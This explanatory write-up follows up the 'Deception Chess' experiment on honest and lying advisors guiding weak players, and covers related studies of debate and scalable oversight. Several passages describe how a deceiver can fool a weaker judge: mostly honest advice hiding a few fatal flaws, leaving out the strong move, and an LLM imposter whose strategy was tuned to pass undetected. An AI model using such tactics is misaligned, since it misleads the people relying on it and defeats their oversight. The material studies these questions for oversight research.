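The commenter also asked whether anybody had stopped to teach Max the notation. Three honest advisors probably would have done so after the first misunderstanding. Having liars in the group does harm if it makes an honest advisor afraid to suggest a break because it might look like a trick. In this game, Conor explained some notation during the opening, and so did Zane, who was there only to clarify the rules. Max still made another notation error on move 15.

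Neither of the two recorded notation errors lost the game. The first was harmless, the second allowed an exchange that would have left Max a pawn ahead, and he meant to play 22... Nxa1. The misunderstanding about the number of liars and the fear of running out of time are more likely explanations for this loss, though Bezzi's doubt is reasonable for beginners in general.

Control games with three honest advisors would help to show why Max lost. Other beginners like him would play Komodo 10 under the same time limit, and the organiser would tell them that all the advice was sincere. If they usually lost too, confusion and haste would be enough to explain Max's defeat, but if they usually won, the likely cause would be the liars or the suspicion they created.

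A second control could separate the effect of distrust from the effect of the lies. The organiser would again use three honest advisors but tell the player that two of them were lying. Any drop in results compared with the first control would come from distrust alone, and any further drop with real liars would come from their lies. Each version would need many games with different beginners, since Max would improve as he played. These controls would be useful even if the confusion is kept in the experiment, because they would show how much of the damage it causes when nobody is lying.

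Another commenter proposed an even simpler first experiment, with no deception and no verbal explanations. A player would play a series of games with one chess engine as advisor to measure their combined rating, then repeat this with stronger engines. Next, the player would get two engines of different strength without knowing which was which. If the player could tell them apart, the rating with both should be close to the rating with only the stronger engine as advisor. The commenter wanted to know whether an 1800 engine and a 2100 one are easier to tell apart than a 2700 and a 3300, and whether players tend to side with the weaker advisor because its moves look more like their own. Such a tendency would have hurt Conor even if Blake and Henri had been honest but weaker players.

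## Single-position tests, the end of the series and larger studies

Each game took more than two hours, and the liars spent much of that time giving good advice. Richard Willis, a strong online player who had offered to take part, suggested showing Player A separate positions instead. He argued that a chess game usually has only a few critical positions, so a liar might lie on just three moves in a full game.

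A later experiment with chess programs supports him on the critical positions. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong program advised a weaker one on a few moves. One well-timed suggestion raised the weaker program's average score from 0.51 to as much as 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. By the rating formula, those gains equal about 150 and 260 rating points. The strong program did not have to persuade the weaker one, though, whereas a liar has to persuade the player to make a move.

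Zane thought separate positions were worth testing but that full games were more realistic, because liars in them have to tell the truth most of the time to avoid getting caught. A deceptive AI might similarly do best with a mostly coherent plan that has a few fatal flaws. Separate positions also leave out gradually building trust, which was aphyer's whole plan in the first game.

Single-position tests also stop A from judging the advisors by how their earlier advice turned out. A reader of the first game had proposed them partly for this reason, and also expected them to be faster and less noisy. The same reader thought such hindsight would be very valuable with real AI systems and might even speed up research enormously. The open question was whether debate could add anything to hindsight, and testing that requires taking hindsight away.

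A can learn more from hindsight when the results are clearer. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their trust to an advisor's record only when they got explicit feedback on the right answers. Without it, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. A chess player's situation is somewhere in between, since nobody tells them the best move but they can easily see that they have lost a queen.

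In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane credited Willis with the idea and asked readers for suitable positions:

- One move should be strictly better than all the others and ideally decide the game.
- The best move should usually be positional, since players can often check a tactical solution. A few tactical puzzles could be mixed in without a label.
- The advisors, on average about 2000 on the US Chess Federation scale, should almost always find the move.
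- A less skilled player should be entirely unable to find it.

The advisors would make their suggestions anonymously. One reader recommended "studies", composed positions in which White must find a forced sequence that wins or draws. The reader warned that most are so hard that even a 2000-rated player would struggle, although the advisors could look up the solutions. Studies also fit Zane's second condition badly, because their solutions are tactical. The first two conditions are hard to combine in any case, because a single move that decides a game usually does so through a concrete sequence.

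### Willis's two written debates

Willis tried the idea himself on 22 November 2023. In *AI debate*, he posted two positions with arguments he had written for imaginary AI advisors. He aimed the post at readers rated below about 1700 on Chess.com.

The text of the first debate was fixed, so readers could only read it and choose a move for Black. Advisor A, the honest one, wanted Qc5, planning to drive White's queen away and bring a bishop to b3. Advisor B wanted to exchange queens with Qxb5 and then put a knight on c5. B objected that Qc5 was too slow and lost a pawn. A answered with a sequence of nine moves for each side, ending in a queen and pawn endgame that A called winning.

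Five readers gave an opinion, and three preferred Qxb5, the weaker move. One of the three, rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, called A's case against Qxb5 "total nonsense". Willis replied that the case was his genuine opinion. Another of the three, rated 1900 on Chess.com, doubted that the long sequence mattered, because the position was not forcing enough to narrow play down to one line.

The third was a user, nem, who guessed at a rating of around 1450. Nem first sided with A, because Qc5 was close to nem's own idea, but could not check A's long sequence and noticed that A had overlooked a good bishop move, so switched to B. A chess engine later confirmed that the bishop move was best. As with Zane in the first game, an honest advisor lost credibility through a real mistake. Nem also spent so much effort checking A that none was left for B, whose arguments might have looked just as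 suspicious.

One of the two readers who favoured Qc5, rated about 1400, distrusted B because B assumed that White would recapture with a pawn and ignored the knight. The other reasoned that Qxb5 looked like a move a person would choose, so Qc5 was probably a surprising improvement that a computer had found, and worried that this clue would partly invalidate the experiment. Willis had actually adapted the position from a book of exercises, but Zane's puzzles would have had the same problem, because a player who knows that somebody chose a position for its difficulty can bet on the less natural move.

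Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in strength. Black was better after either one, though he expected White to hold a draw after Qxb5. Choosing the wrong advisor therefore made little difference, and even a strong player could reasonably disagree with the engine.

The second debate was open to questions from readers, and the recommended moves were much further apart. Advisor C recommended the quiet pawn move h3 for White, and advisor D recommended h4, preparing an attack. Nem asked each of them about several continuations, then bluffed, claiming to have decided to trust neither and asking whether g5 or Kh1 was better. Nem eventually played h4, about 75% confident that D was honest.

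D was the liar. Engines measure an advantage in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White, and Willis reported these evaluations:

| Move | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| h3, recommended by C | +2 |
| g5 or Kh1, from nem's bluff | 0 |
| h4, recommended by D | −2 |

Trusting D cost nem the equivalent of four pawns. Either move from the bluff would have cost only two.

D had claimed that if Black answered h4 by capturing the pawn on g4, White could win a rook for a knight. Nem saw that White came out ahead in material and accepted the claim. Nem asked about other replies, mainly a knight move to e4, but never asked C about the capture on g4. Afterwards nem checked the position with an engine and still could not see, six moves in, why Black was winning. Nem estimated that finding the mistake would have taken at least two more questions to C, and called the 75% overconfident.

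When nem asked about Kh1 earlier, C had described the same captures and explained that Black would be slightly better despite losing material, because the position was blocked and White's rooks would struggle. This gave nem good reason to doubt D's claim about h4 as well, but nem does not seem to have made the connection.

Willis thought nem should have asked C about D's justification for h4, or about D's plan against h3. Either question would have brought out the disagreement, though nem would still have had to decide whom to believe. In Willis's format, the advisors answered only nem's questions and did not respond to each other, so nem had to find the weak point without help. This made the task harder than the 2018 debate proposal intended.

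Willis also wrote for both sides, which limits what the result can show. He suspected that nem was bluffing about g5 and Kh1, so both advisors treated it as a bluff. Two separate advisors might have reacted differently. Willis also controlled how persuasive each side was, so nem's mistake may partly reflect a more persuasive case for h4 than for h3.

### How much a single recommendation reveals

The LessWrong user Muireall suggested the simpler experiment with two chess engines and no deception, and wanted its results before asking how much harm lying does. Muireall also gave a rough argument that one move usually reveals very little.

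Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3500, and a 300-point difference distinguishes two players reasonably well, so there are about ten distinguishable levels. Suppose a game consists of 30 equally important moves and the stronger player has a small advantage on each. The total advantage grows in proportion to the number of moves, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. A single move therefore separates players √30, or about 5.5, times less well than a whole game, so the ten levels shrink to fewer than two.

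Muireall also considered the possibility that most moves hardly matter and rare blunders decide games. In that case, a single recommendation at a decisive moment can reveal nearly as much as an entire game. Max's loss of his queen fits this description, and Zane's puzzle criteria would have selected such moments by design.

If all moves matter equally, a player who cannot tell the engines apart and guesses should end up with a rating about halfway between the ratings reached with each engine alone. If blunders decide games, the player's rating should end up near the lower one, because following the weaker engine half the time still means making many of its blunders. Muireall proposed three versions of the experiment, in which the player would see only the recommended moves and their scores, could explore the engines' analysis, or could use the engines in any way, including playing them against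 each other. But Muireall was not motivated to run it and doubted that any result would change people's minds about more important questions.

A player choosing between recommended moves can also go wrong because the best move isn't among them. Chris Land, who holds the international chess title of FIDE Master, described an exercise in which he stops at a position, offers his students three moves and asks which is best. The students compare the three and explain their choice, but miss a fourth move that gives immediate checkmate. A lying advisor could exploit this by recommending a weak move, comparing it with even weaker ones and never mentioning the strong one.

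Everything the liar says in that comparison can be true, so checking the liar's claims would not help. An honest advisor can counter the trick by naming the strong move, but has to see it first. Zane sometimes missed the strong move in the first game, and the honest advisor in Willis's fixed debate missed the best bishop move.

In January 2024 Land posted his own version of Deception Chess, built around specific positions. Players discuss how good particular moves are and then learn the "perfect" answer. Some rounds might have no deceivers. Land expected that against a reasonably strong opponent, almost any human advice would look deceptive, even if the advisor meant well.

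### How the series ended

Zane could not find enough advisors. LordWilmgaddark wrote in a Chess.com recruitment thread, *Deception Chess*, that few people had signed up, especially people strong enough to advise, and later added that the organiser had cancelled the experiment. Zane ran only the two games, so apparently nobody played the puzzles.

A later commenter on the write-up of the first game, *Deception Chess*, thought the experiment gave little evidence about whether people can get AI systems to do alignment research for them. The commenter still liked it because Zane had carried it out quickly and competently, and wanted more people to gather weak evidence on important questions. Zane called the concept interesting but was unsure how much praise two games deserved.

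Another comment suggested replacing all five participants with language models that could consult chess programs of various strengths. Nobody would then have to find four people with suitable ratings who were free for the same three hours. Nobody seems to have published exactly this experiment, but *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes a similar one.

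Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against a chess engine set to a rating of 2200. On each turn, another engine offered four moves of different quality without saying which was best. Each copy analysed one move, read the others' analyses, recommended a move and voted. In some games, one of the four was an imposter that secretly worked out whether its assigned move was good, publicly gave it the opposite grade, then argued for a weak move that was not bad enough to look suspicious. An automated search improved the imposter's strategies over many rounds.

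Each version consisted of 20 games. The table gives the median evaluation of the final position in hundredths of a pawn:

| Team | Median final evaluation |
|---|---|
| One agent playing alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| Three honest agents and a weak but honest one | +91 |
| Three honest agents and an imposter with an improved strategy | −284.5 |
| The same, after a warning that one agent might be an imposter | +145 |
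| Four honest agents, after the same warning | +46.5 |

The warning helped a great deal when there was an imposter, but when there was none, the agents accused each other and sometimes themselves, and the team lost most of its advantage. This result suggests that suspicion alone can do considerable harm, and Deception Chess had no similar control for distrust. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because the significance test combined four statistics, including how much the agents reasoned before voting.

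Gemini also missed 61% of imposters when given the full discussions, mostly because it treated agents as honest if they seemed to argue in good faith for a plausible move.

The set-up differs from Deception Chess in ways that mostly favour the team. Honest agents outnumber the imposter three to one, and no weak player makes the decision. The best move is always among the four, so Land's trick cannot work. The agents have no memory of earlier turns, so each turn is a separate single-position test and an imposter cannot build up trust as aphyer did.

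### Larger studies of weaker judges

Some larger studies have measured how often a weaker judge reaches the truth with help from a stronger advisor. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about their topic. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, with three short turns each.

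The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single copy argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Some of the gain from debate may be less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below chance. Guessing the second time would have brought them to 50%, so only the last 7.6 points show them doing better than chance.

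Combining several people's answers worked better. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Zane had been willing to let Player A consult other inexperienced players, and these results suggest that they might have helped.

The judges in these debates had an easier job than Player A in some respects, because they faced one honest and one dishonest side and made only one decision. But they could not question the debaters. Carro and colleagues also found mixed results when weaker language models judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Results from an automated Deception Chess might therefore be weak evidence of how people would do.

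*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had already found that debate helped language-model judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but gave mixed results on other tasks. Chess belongs with these harder tasks, since everybody sees the whole board.

A judge can also fail when nobody is lying. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got research suggestions from the same model. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, about as often as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

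Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Many took their failure to find a contradiction as support for the answer. Nem had similarly accepted D's claim about h4 after finding no flaw in it. But GPT-4 was fallible rather than deceptive, and there was no second advisor with an interest in exposing its mistakes. The study therefore shows that checking can go badly even without deception, but it does not show how much an honest advisor arguing against the model would help.

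A wider gap in ability should make all of this harder. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths compete as overseers and deceivers, and rated them with the formula used for chess players. Their games included debate and Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. They then considered a chain of models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. From the fitted ratings, they calculated the overseers' chance of success with the best number of steps when the strongest deceiver was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

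The result was 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for Mafia. A judge choosing at random between two sides would be right half the time, so even the debate figure is not reassuring. Deception Chess shares features with both games because the advisors argue before a judge and hide their roles. However, the 400 points measure general ability rather than chess strength, so they cannot be compared directly with the gap between Max and his advisors.

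Whether an honest critic helps also depends on what the judge does with the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong language model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it.

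Conor was a far better player than Max, so he met the first condition on move 22 of the second game. Max either did not check Conor's objection or did not understand it. In the study, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, limiting each chess advisor to one recommendation and one answer would lose little. But none of the models was told to deceive, and the judge could test a program or a puzzle solution against the stated problem, which is not possible with a positional chess move.
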